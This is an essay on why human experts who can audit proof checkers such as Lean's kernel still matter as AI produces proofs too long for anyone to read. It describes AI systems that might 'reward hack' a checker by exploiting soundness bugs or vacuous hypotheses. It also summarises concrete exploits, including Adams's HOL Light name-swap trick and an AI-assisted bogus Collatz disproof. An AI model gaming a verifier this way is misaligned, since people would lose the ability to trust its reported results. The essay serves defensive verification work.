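# Keeping human experts who can audit proof checkers as AI takes over mathematics

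## Proof checkers and the people who understand them

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematics as code and checks every step. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. They have existed for decades, and some mathematicians turned to them when a proof was too long for referees to vouch for. Fukui (2026) recounts the standard example in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of referees spent years on it and would say only that they were "99% certain" it was correct. Hales had meanwhile started a project to write out the whole proof for a computer to check, which took until 2014.

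AI systems now write proofs of this kind in days, and the proofs are so long that no one will read them. The safeguard against false theorems is the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof. Few people know a kernel well enough to find a fault in one. How worrying this is depends on what a kernel does.

### From source code to verdict

Take a fact nobody doubts: if x is at most y, and y is at most z, then x is at most z + 1. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, uses it to introduce Lean. With the letters changed, the source code is:

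```
theorem two_steps (x y z : Nat) (p : x ≤ y) (q : y ≤ z) :
    x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have r : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans p q
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le r
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement, which introduces three natural numbers and two hypotheses, p and q, and then gives the conclusion. The last two lines build the proof. The first derives x ≤ z from the hypotheses, and the second applies the library fact that any number at most z is also at most z + 1. The words `have` and `exact` are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof rather than the proof itself.

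The language reference that Lean's developers publish describes what happens next. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Then comes elaboration, which translates the tree into Lean's much simpler core logic, running the tactics and filling in whatever the author left out. The result is a proof term, the complete low-level record of the proof. Minus some bookkeeping, it looks like this:

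```
fun x y z p q =>
  Nat.le_succ_of_le x z (Nat.le_trans x y z p q)
```

This is a program that takes three numbers and two proofs and returns a proof. Lean relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which a proposition is a type (in the programmer's sense, a kind of data) and a proof of it is a program of that type. For instance, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a program has the expected type.

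The kernel receives the term and the statement, but not the tactics. It checks the term from the inside out. `Nat.le_trans`, which it has already checked, takes a proof of x ≤ y and a proof of y ≤ z. The hypotheses p and q have exactly those types, so the inner expression has type x ≤ z. A term with p and q swapped would fail here. `Nat.le_succ_of_le` takes this proof of x ≤ z and returns a proof that x is at most the successor of z, the number after z. Finally, the kernel compares this type with the statement. If one has "successor of z" where the other has "z + 1", the kernel unfolds the definition of addition until the two match. It then accepts the proof and adds `two_steps` to its environment, the stock of facts that later proofs can use.

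*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, identifies that last comparison as the step where the kernel determines whether a proof is correct. The comparison is trivial for z + 1. For the full logic, the kernel also has to handle user-defined data types, recursion and a hierarchy of "universes" that stops types from containing themselves, all of which takes code that can have bugs. Still, *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), a paper by users of Lean, puts the kernel at only about 5,000 lines of C++, compared with millions of lines for the tactics, the elaborator and Mathlib, Lean's main library. Lean relies on the kernel to check proofs because it is so much smaller than the rest of the code. A buggy tactic can produce a bad proof term, but the kernel will then reject it.

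### Two designs

Lean and Rocq satisfy the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. The system may search for a proof by any means, as long as it produces a proof term in a small language. Anyone who wants to believe the theorem can ignore the search and trust only the program that checks the term. Lean can also export the term to a file, and an independently written checker can then check it again without running any of Lean's code.

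Robin Milner's LCF design, named after his proof assistant, doesn't require storing proofs. Milner created a programming language, ML, with abstract types, which are kinds of data that only a fixed set of functions can create. In LCF, the abstract type is "theorem", and the functions are the rules of inference. One such rule, modus ponens, takes the theorem "P implies Q" and the theorem P and returns the theorem Q. To prove the fact above, a program would start from the stored theorem that ≤ is transitive, call modus ponens a few times, and end with a value of type "theorem". The ML compiler prevents any other code from creating such a value, so any theorem that exists must have been derived by the rules, and the system can discard the steps. Isabelle and HOL Light descend from this design.

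In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, prefers Milner's approach. He compares storing proof terms to driving everywhere with a spare car on a trailer, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel missed. He also objects to how much the systems with proof terms put in their kernels. Lean's kernel has data types and recursion built in. In Isabelle, people construct both outside the kernel from a few primitive axioms. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks, but a mistake in it cannot make the logic inconsistent.

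The second objection seems stronger, but it applies to rich logics, and storing a proof doesn't require one. A stranger can check an exported proof with their own program. If an LCF system keeps no record of the proof, only a script is left, and checking the theorem again means running that script in the same system.

### Why one proof of False is enough

Each of these logics has a proposition, usually written False, that is supposed to have no proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a soundness bug as a fault in the kernel that lets someone prove false statements, which concretely means getting the kernel to certify a proof of False.

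Once the kernel has accepted both P and not-P, it will accept a proof of any statement. For example, "P or 2 + 2 = 5" follows from P, because an "or" needs only one true half. But not-P rules out the first half, which leaves 2 + 2 = 5. The argument uses nothing specific to 2 + 2 = 5, so it works for any other statement, including the negation of any theorem in the library. Lean does this in a single step, with a rule that turns a proof of False into a proof of any statement.

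A soundness bug doesn't affect proofs already in the library that never touch it, and a mathematician working in good faith would have to be unlucky to hit one. But it means we can't infer that a theorem is true just because the kernel accepted its proof, and that inference matters most when nobody has any other reason to believe the proof. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports that sceptics worry AI systems will "reward hack", meaning that a system trained to get proofs accepted may find a hole in the checker as readily as it finds a proof. Buzzard himself considers a Lean check strong evidence, provided somebody does certain tests first.

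A soundness bug differs from both a false assumption and a badly worded theorem. Anyone can add a contradictory axiom to a Lean file and prove False from it, but Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and the bad one will be included. A soundness bug doesn't appear in that list. With a badly worded theorem, the kernel certifies a correct proof of a statement that doesn't mean what its author thinks. Finding that mistake takes a reader who knows the mathematics but needn't know anything about kernels.

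### Proofs that nobody reads

Until recently, a person usually understood a proof before the computer checked it, so the kernel provided a second check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the company's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. There was no paper; Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* had described 13 million lines that Claude produced in 11 days, over five times the size of Mathlib. Aryal puts OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics at 26 million lines. Some projects have a policy of not reading the proofs. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026),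 which describes nearly two million lines, calls line-by-line inspection neither realistic nor meaningful as a test. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that runs from software down to chip design, in which "no proof is reviewed by the human, ever".

Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the Riemann proof's code, and volunteers had confirmed that its main theorem was Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis and run several checkers over the exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities then certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Fukui points out that they did so before anyone had written out the argument for human readers. Mathematicians have good reason to accept the theorem, but that reason consists almost entirely of facts about checkers, so it matters who can tell whether a checker is any good.

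### The argument for keeping auditors

Call a person an auditor if they can examine a checker's logic, its code and the software and hardware it runs on, and find faults there, without taking the checker's own word for anything. The argument for making sure that such people continue to exist has six premises:

1. Someone must be able to audit proof checkers.
2. Better tools do not remove that need.
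3. Few people can do it.
4. Automating mathematics reduces the supply of such people and the practice they get.
5. The expertise is slow to rebuild once lost.
6. Keeping it costs an acceptable amount.

People do or could dispute each of these claims, and some matter more than others. If the second is false, because tools can do the auditor's job, the other four after the first hardly matter. If only the fourth is false, everyone still depends on a small group, but there is no particular reason to think it is about to shrink.

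The first premise is close to what the designers of proof assistants had in mind. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, says the checking program is small "so that people can audit it". *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, lists what someone who believes a Lean proof has to trust, from the engineers who wrote the kernel down to the compiler and the operating system. It wrongly includes the AI model's chain of reasoning, because the kernel checks the proof term regardless of where it came from. Fukui, on the other side, finds it reassuring that anyone can run the kernel again. Rerunning it helps against tampering or a faulty machine, but not against a bug in the kernel, which will give the same wrong answer on every computer.

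The obvious reply is to run different or better kernels, which challenges the second premise. For two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, there is a machine-checked theorem that no bogus proof can get past them, as long as the axioms of set theory are consistent. If those guarantees hold up, it is fair to ask what an auditor would still have to check.

The history of Lean suggests that very few people understand proof checkers well enough to audit them. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, only two people added code to Lean for several years after 2015: its creator, Leonardo de Moura, and Sebastian Ullrich, who had arrived as a master's student. But *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes writing a checker as "well within the realm of what is achievable for citizen scientists", and third parties have written several. Writing a checker may not be the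 same skill as finding the flaw in someone else's, but it must be a good part of it.

The fourth premise is harder to judge, because AI is bringing people into contact with proof assistants at the same time as it takes over the work. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who had never written any Lean, formalised most of an argument in number theory with AI agents doing most of the typing. Formalising it taught him where his own proof failed, but it is unclear whether it taught him anything about how Lean checks proofs. AI is also taking over some of the checking. Sutherland (2026) notes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

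It is also unclear how long it takes to train an auditor. Ullrich finished his doctoral thesis, which documents the current version of Lean, in 2023, about eight years after he started. But he was contributing long before he finished, and later students can read his thesis, so a replacement would probably need less than eight years.

Money has been available for building and using proof checkers, but a funder could pay for a great deal of that work without training anyone to audit the software. The Simons Foundation's account mentions $20 million from one donor for a centre at Carnegie Mellon University and $5 million from Simons Foundation International for the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that de Moura and Ullrich set up in 2023 to develop Lean. Anthropic offers grants that could go to improving Lean or Mathlib.

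## What it takes to audit a machine-checked proof and its checker

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997, published in an Oxford University Press book in 1998), the computer scientist Robert Pollack imagined handing somebody a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and asked how it could give them a reason to believe the theorem. No such proof existed then, though Anthropic has one now. Pollack split the problem into two questions. The first is whether the file really contains a derivation in the stated logic, which a machine can answer if you trust the machine. The second is whether the derived formula states Fermat's Last Theorem. No machine can answer this, because somebody has to compare the formula with an idea that exists only informally.

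A machine-checked proof and its checker need different kinds of audit. A statement audit means reading a formal theorem and its definitions to see whether they express what people claim they do. A checker audit means looking for faults in the checker and whatever it runs on. For a theorem about finite groups, the best person to audit the statement is a group theorist who can read some Lean, while the best person to audit the checker may know no group theory.

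### Reading the statement

Buzzard's example of a bad statement, in his Xena post, is only two lines long. With the names changed, it is:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

The statement that xᵏ + yᵏ ≠ zᵏ for all natural numbers x, y, z and all k ≥ 3 is false in Lean, although it compiles without errors and looks right. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring x and y to be positive would fix the statement.

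This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement unless the checker has a soundness bug. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are worse. Suppose someone adds the requirement that x and y are positive but leaves in a stray hypothesis that x times y is 0. No numbers satisfy both, so the theorem holds because there are no cases to check, and the kernel will correctly accept a very short proof. Jason Rute (2025), who worked on the Kepler formalisation, raised this kind of problem in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion he started on the Lean community's forum. He worried that AI systems might make a proof look believable by means as sophisticated as a soundness bug or as simple as contradictory hypotheses.

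According to Pollack, a statement auditor has to read the statement, any assumptions, the definitions that the statement uses, the definitions that those use, and so on, but not the lemmas or the proof. He thought this would be no harder than reading the statement, assumptions and definitions in an ordinary paper. He was right about Fermat's theorem, because the definitions are those of addition and powers.

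The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, which includes some infinite families and 26 "sporadic" exceptions. Its formal statement is a few lines long, but Buzzard found that the file imports over 250,000 lines of Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Human experts check the definitions in Mathlib, but most of the sporadic groups are in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. Tau Ceti's human contributors review its roadmap and don't aim to curate mathematics the way Mathlib does. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and the mathematicians best placed to do it are ageing.

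He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. But a proof doesn't rule out errors that make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, such as a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list or a definition of "simple" that is too strict. This argument also assumes that the checker is sound, so a mathematician who relies on it is relying on somebody else's audit of the checker.

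A formal statement of an open conjecture has no accompanying proof to suggest that its definitions are right. One proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counted around 38, or about one in eight, where the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw a paper listed with Lean code might assume so. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4.

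These audits need judgement as well as patience. In January 2026 Tomas Skrivan, a Lean user, looked up the formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem used in a claimed solution. He remembered the repository as mostly AI-generated and said of the statement, "Honestly, I think it is wrong" (Vergo and Skrivan, 2026). He pointed out that a solution came with a real number T. If T is the time up to which the solution exists, it is finite, whereas the prize problem concerns solutions that last forever. Noticing this requires some knowledge of fluid equations and some ability to read Lean. OpenAI's own Navier–Stokes result needed the same attention. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a review of the 166-page report on the result that includes checking the Lean statement against the mathematical claim.

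Timothy Chow, replying to Rute, thought famous conjectures were more tractable, though still not easy, and that an average referee would find it very hard to match a lemma in a preprint with its Lean version. Another participant, Elliot Glazer, doubted there was better advice for such a referee than "consult a Lean expert". So mathematicians who read Lean are also in short supply, but a mathematician can fix that by learning to read it.

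An auditor reads a theorem as the system displays it, and the display can be misleading. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Mark Adams gets HOL Light to display the theorem `?x. !y. y = x`, in which `?` means "there is" and `!` means "for all". It appears to say that some number equals every number. HOL Light has actually proved that some x equals v, where v is a variable that Adams has named "!y. y". Pollack had already warned that if you don't know how the symbols on the screen relate to the formula inside the checker, it doesn't matter how trustworthy the checker is. In Lean, custom notation creates a similar danger, and some external checkers can print a statement without it.

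### Buzzard's four questions

Getting the statement right is the first of four things that Buzzard wants to know about a Lean repository, particularly one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

When he wrote in November 2026, people had not yet worked through these questions for many of the papers in OpenAI's collection, though he had no reason to expect failures.

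Compiling a proof takes no expertise, but it can take a lot of hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran them in a sandbox in case they harmed his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled. Ideally, an outside check wouldn't depend on a computer provided by the company being checked. But dozens of people compiled the even longer Riemann proof within a day, so access to big machines is probably more a nuisance than a barrier.

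*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, gives the official procedure for answering the last two questions, as a series of increasingly strict checks. It distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user, and it classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

The most basic check in Lean is to look for the blue double tick that the editor shows once the kernel has accepted a proof. This rules out gaps in the proof of that theorem and accidental bugs in tactics, but not gaps in the earlier results that the theorem uses. To find those, the user runs `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on. Lean turns an unfinished proof into an axiom called `sorryAx`, so a gap in any of those results will appear in the list.

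A program can add a theorem to Lean's environment without sending it to the kernel. To catch this, lean4checker reads the compiled files and runs the stored proofs through the kernel. But it doesn't validate the format of those files, so an attacker could craft a malformed one. A hostile library could also take over the computer during the build, after which no check run on that computer can be trusted.

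The strictest procedure uses a tool called Comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement, without a proof, in a "challenge" file and lists the axioms the proof may use. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the proof term. Outside the sandbox, it replays the term in Lean's kernel, an independent checker, or both, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the challenge file. The current edition of The Lean Language Reference recommends this procedure whenever a proof might be malicious, which by its definition includes AI proofs that nobody has reviewed.

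Most of these tools seem to have been built in response to cheating. Niels Voss, another participant in Rute's discussion, pieced together the history. In September 2023 Jannis Limperg built a proof of False that `#print axioms` didn't flag, and Voss believes this inspired lean4checker. In April 2025 a user noticed that some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system, were invalid because they relied on a bug that let an old version of Lean fill a gap with `sorry` without warning. `#print axioms` would have caught this, but the episode led Rute to ask for a standard checker, and Voss thinks that request may have led to Comparator.

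The developers list five assumptions that remain even after the strictest check: Lean's logic is sound, Comparator's own code is correct, the sandbox is secure, no bug affects all the checkers at once, and the challenge file contains no mistakes or deception. Checking the last assumption is a matter for a statement audit, and checking the other four is the checker auditor's job.

In practice, problems may be much more common in the statements than in the kernels. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on a website written by an AI model, describes how the site applied Buzzard's four questions to its own 26 small Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two of the files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files prove. The sample is small and the site was checking itself. It also can't be used to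 estimate how often a kernel is wrong, because nobody was trying to fool one.

### A partial audit of the Kepler proof

Adams proposed a way of auditing large formal proofs and tried it on part of Flyspeck, Hales's formalisation of the Kepler conjecture.

The statement is a pleasant contrast to the one about simple groups. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, represent a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set of their centres, any two of which must be at least 2 apart. Their theorem is that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres inside a sphere of radius r around the origin is at most

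πr³/√18 + cr².

A good undergraduate could follow the argument that this is Kepler's conjecture. The sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the count by r³ gives the density, give or take the balls that stick out at the edge. That density is at most π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r goes to zero, which leaves Kepler's bound of π/√18, or about 0.74.

The proof itself took about 20 person-years and has roughly 500,000 lines of script. Most of it is in HOL Light, but the team used Isabelle to classify the graphs that describe possible counterexamples, and the HOL Light proof takes the result as an assumption. Another part consists of some 23,000 inequalities, which took about 5,000 processor-hours to verify across around 600 separate sessions. To combine the sessions, the team modified HOL Light to accept a theorem from another session without its proof, provided that the theorem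 rested on exactly the same definitions and axioms in both.

Adams sorts the worries about a machine-checked proof into six groups: results that nobody can reproduce, a wrong statement, contradictory axioms, unsound inference, misleading display, and pieces from different sessions that don't fit together. He thinks an auditor should assume bad intentions. For Flyspeck, Hales had broken the main text into about 700 lemmas and paid a cash bounty for each, and a contributor who knew of a back door might have used it. To show that this was possible, Adams doctored a Flyspeck script that he reproduces in his paper. The altered theorem is false, but HOL Light proves it anyway, and Adams tells the reader this only several pages later. An AI system trained with a reward for every accepted proof has much the same incentive as Hales's contributors.

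Reading half a million lines to look for tricks like that would be hopeless, so Adams instead reruns the project in its original system, exports the basic inference steps, and imports them into a second system that he trusts more. The auditor then examines only the final state of the second system: its display settings, its axioms, and the theorem with its definitions. If a trick in the scripts had fooled HOL Light, the import into the second system should fail.

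Adams audited the main text of the Flyspeck proof by exporting it and importing it into HOL Zero, a system he designed to be easy to trust. On a modest computer, the original scripts ran in about 3.5 hours, the export took 7 hours and the import took 6, which is impressively fast for 1.3 billion inference steps. HOL Zero displayed the same theorem and no new axioms. Adams says the audit was only partial. He had worked on Flyspeck, so he wasn't independent, and he left out the inequalities and the graphs. He also didn't review the theorem's assumptions about them, which expand into expressions so large that reading them would be "a mammoth task".

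### The layers of a checker

Adams could leave the proof unread because he trusted HOL Zero, whose logical core is about 1,250 lines of code. Pollack similarly advised people who can't read a proof to read a simple checker until they understand it. His essay includes J Moore's remark that the code of the early prover NQTHM was for a long time longer than all the proofs people had checked with it, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs. With a kernel of 5,000 lines and proofs of 13 million, reading the proofs is no longer the easier option.

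Pollack proposed a small library of checkers, refereed by experts, for readers who won't read a checker themselves. Most mathematicians are such readers, and the referees would in effect be auditors. These auditors need to examine several things.

Auditors first need to know whether the logic itself is consistent, meaning that a program applying its rules perfectly could never derive False. Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so logicians prove it relative to another theory, usually set theory. For Lean, Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro did most of this work. They showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if the standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, remain consistent when you add infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist.

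*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a stronger result. Any statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in that extended set theory. The earlier result connected the two systems only in terms of whether they contradict themselves. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, can be restated in terms of natural numbers, so the new result guarantees that if it has a valid Lean proof, it also has a proof from those set-theoretic axioms.

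Checking an argument like this requires graduate-level set theory and type theory, and many mathematicians have neither. In the blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, a writer who first looked at Lean in 2015 recalls trying Carneiro's account of its logic and finding it "a little over my head". This knowledge does not go out of date quickly, because the theorem remains true for as long as the developers leave the logic unchanged.

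An auditor next checks whether the kernel's code implements that logic. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes July's bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture to a mistake in this code, not to Lean's metatheory. An auditor can read the code, test it with deliberately strange inputs, compare it with other implementations, or study a machine-checked proof that it is correct.

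Some proof checkers are much harder to audit than others. About a decade ago, Adams counted 900 lines in HOL Light's logical core and more than 13,000 in that of Rocq, then called Coq. He counted everything that could make the system unsound, so his figure for HOL Light is higher than the "few hundred lines" that Hales and colleagues give for the kernel. Isabelle's trusted code came to perhaps 18,000 lines. Adams wrote that very few people fully understood Isabelle's core system or Rocq's logical core, and he listed recent inconsistencies in both. One of the Rocq bugs affected data types with more than 255 constructors. A programmer would recognise 255 as the largest number that fits in one byte, but a mathematician would have no reason to think of it.

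So an auditor at this layer has to know both type theory and how programs go wrong. Few people know both, and the knowledge goes out of date. Lean's developers are now reworking the kernel. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Arthur Adjedj is writing the changes, while Joachim Breitner reviews them and updates a separate, verified kernel to match. Someone who mastered the code in 2024 and then stopped following it would have a good deal to relearn.

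The axioms a proof uses are much easier to audit. A normal Lean proof relies on at most three: that propositions which imply each other are equal, the axiom of choice, and a rule for treating related objects as equal. Anyone can learn in an afternoon to read the list and be suspicious of a fourth. Knowing which changes to the list are harmless takes a bit more knowledge. Artificial Wasteland found a one-line theorem about even numbers whose list gained the axiom of choice between two versions of Lean, only because Lean had started to look up a library fact by a different route. The theorem's meaning had not changed. Some computations also add axioms because the user has let compiled code do the arithmetic instead of the kernel. Deciding whether to accept one of those axioms requires judging whether the compiler can be trusted.

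Export and replay raise the question of whether the second checker read a proof of the intended theorem. Adams points out that a faulty exporter could produce a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so a bare "yes" from a checker isn't worth much. The checker should also show what it has checked, as HOL Zero does. An auditor here has to understand file formats, sandboxes and how a hostile program might escape from a sandbox. Apart from the scale, this is ordinary software security. De Moura admits that the current method for external checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which already has over 50 million lines, and people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of more than a billion. His team is working on more compact export formats and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

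The compiler, the runtime (the code that manages memory and large numbers while the program runs) and the hardware are at the bottom. A correct kernel is no use if the machine doesn't execute it faithfully. Adams gives a five-line program that proves False in HOL Light using only legitimate inference rules. HOL Light stored the name of each logical constant as a piece of text, and its programming language, OCaml, let users alter text in place. The program takes the theorem "true", changes the constant's name from T to F so that the theorem now reads "false", uses it to derive the real "false", and then changes the name back, leaving no trace. The rules of the logic and the kernel's implementation of them were correct, but the kernel's author had relied on names staying the same.

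The usual protection against accidental faults at this level is to repeat the check with different machines or checkers. Hales's team checked the inequalities on Microsoft's cloud in the summer of 2014. That October they got identical results on different machines at Radboud University, in a run that took about 9,370 processor-hours. Pollack thought it unlikely that a platform fault would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would make the same mistake. Adams agrees that the risk is small, but warns that two checkers from the same team, or with critical code in common, are less independent than they look. De Moura takes the risk seriously enough that Lean now offers a version of its kernel that stops if something corrupts its memory, rather than continuing and possibly giving a wrong answer.

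Compilers, hardware and security take years to learn well, but the software industry employs many people who have learned them, and their jobs don't depend on how people do mathematics. Fewer people have the skills to audit the logic and especially the kernel, which requires understanding both the logic and the code.

The table lists what each layer requires of someone with a doctorate in mathematics, but not in logic. The training times are rough guesses based on the length of comparable university courses.

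| What the auditor examines | Skills needed | What an ordinary mathematician lacks | Time to learn it | How long it stays current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and definitions | The relevant mathematics; reading Lean | Reading Lean and knowing its library's conventions | Weeks to months | Years, with some changes in the library |
| Logic and metatheory | Set theory, type theory, consistency proofs | Most of it | One to two years | As long as the logic stays the same |
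| Kernel code | Type theory, programming, experience of how checkers fail | Nearly all of it | Several years | Until the next major rewrite, unless the auditor keeps up |
| Axioms in use | Reading the list; some logic for unfamiliar axioms | Very little | An afternoon for the standard three | Years |
| Export and replay | File formats, sandboxing, software security | Nearly all of it, though running the tools is easy | Days to run them, perhaps a year to audit them | Until the tools or formats change |
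| Compiler, runtime and hardware | Compilers, memory management, computer architecture | All of it | Several years | The principles last; details change with each version |

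## The Lean and Rocq bugs of 2026 and who caught them

In 2026 people found seven soundness bugs in Rocq and about as many in Lean's kernel, usually with the help of AI. The record of who found, diagnosed and fixed each bug is the best available evidence of what human experts still contribute to a checker audit.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep applying one rule, halving the number if it is even and tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd, you will always reach 1. As Paulson notes, extensive testing has never turned up a counterexample, but language models have recently been good at finding counterexamples to other conjectures, so a disproof wouldn't have been absurd.

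On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Kumar knows the field well, having helped build CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it is correct. The disproof had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. A copy of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, written in Rust by Chris Bailey, also accepted it.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan cut the disproof of Collatz down to a small proof of False and reported it. The small proof gave the developers far fewer places to look for the bug than the long disproof would have. According to de Moura's postmortem, his team proposed a fix one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean Focused Research Organization, reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the release containing the fix to the same day.

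The fault was a missing check in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. You define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, you could define a tree as a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because "tree" appears inside another type, "list". The kernel first turns a nested definition into a simpler one. Parts of the original could drop out at this step, and the kernel never checked them.

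Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because the elaborator catches the bad definition before it reaches the kernel. So the bug mainly endangered people checking proofs from a source they had reason to distrust. It gives little reason to doubt that Lean catches honest mistakes. In October, OpenAI retracted three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and Xena points out that none of the three came with Lean code.

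Nanoda doesn't have the same bug, and its current version would have rejected the disproof. The copy that accepted it was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. That copy checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it omitted a different check, which let through an expression in the disproof. Jeremy Chen had already reported this second bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean.

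One proof exploiting two unrelated bugs in two programs would be a remarkable coincidence. Kumar thinks the timing was coincidental, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available. If the model had seen the report, then publishing a bug in one checker helps attackers target anyone who hasn't updated that checker.

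A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the code from the kernel. Adams had warned about this kind of shared code.

Paulson took the case as further evidence that storing proofs for a second checker is wasted effort, since the second checker was fooled too. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because fooling both programs took two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both. He seems to be right about this case, since the copy of nanoda was out of date. But it was only a week old, and updating that often is a lot to ask of users.

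Somebody also had to choose the right kind of fix. Some proposed restricting metaprogramming, which lets users write programs that produce Lean code, so that nobody could express the attack. De Moura called this misguided. An attacker has other ways to get a bad definition to the kernel, so the kernel must be able to reject it without help from the rest of Lean.

The one-hour fix also needed a follow-up after Arthur Adjedj raised a related case. The developers wrote a second change that makes the kernel enforce a stricter rule on such definitions. That change reached users in version 4.33.1, dated August 21, more than three weeks after the first fix (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.1*, 2026).

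### The other bugs

The first bugs were in Rocq, where a researcher using Claude found seven in March 2026 with help from Rocq's developers. That help could have been anything from explaining how the kernel works to confirming a finished report, so we can't tell from this case alone how much the researcher needed the developers. Paulson traces a number of Rocq's soundness bugs to the way its kernel handles recursive functions.

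Shortly before the Collatz affair, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find a soundness bug in Lean. The kernel applied a check to definitions and theorems but not to a third kind of declaration. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which announced the fix on July 22, plays down the danger. A hostile program could use the bug only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. People who used Comparator, the strict procedure for untrusted proofs, were safe.

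Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. He too was well qualified, since he had written an independent checker for an earlier version of Lean. The search found several more programming mistakes. By August 1, de Moura had reported that his team had fixed them all and that nanoda caught them all.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) sorts these six changes to Lean by seriousness. Three fixed real soundness bugs, and a fourth fixed a possible one. The fifth didn't involve a soundness bug, and the sixth affected only code that Lean already marks as partial or unsafe. Of the three confirmed bugs, only one affected people who used Comparator, and then only if they hadn't also run a checker like nanoda. A user who heard that an AI had found six faults in the kernel would want to know which ones could affect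 them, and working that out requires understanding how each fault could reach a user.

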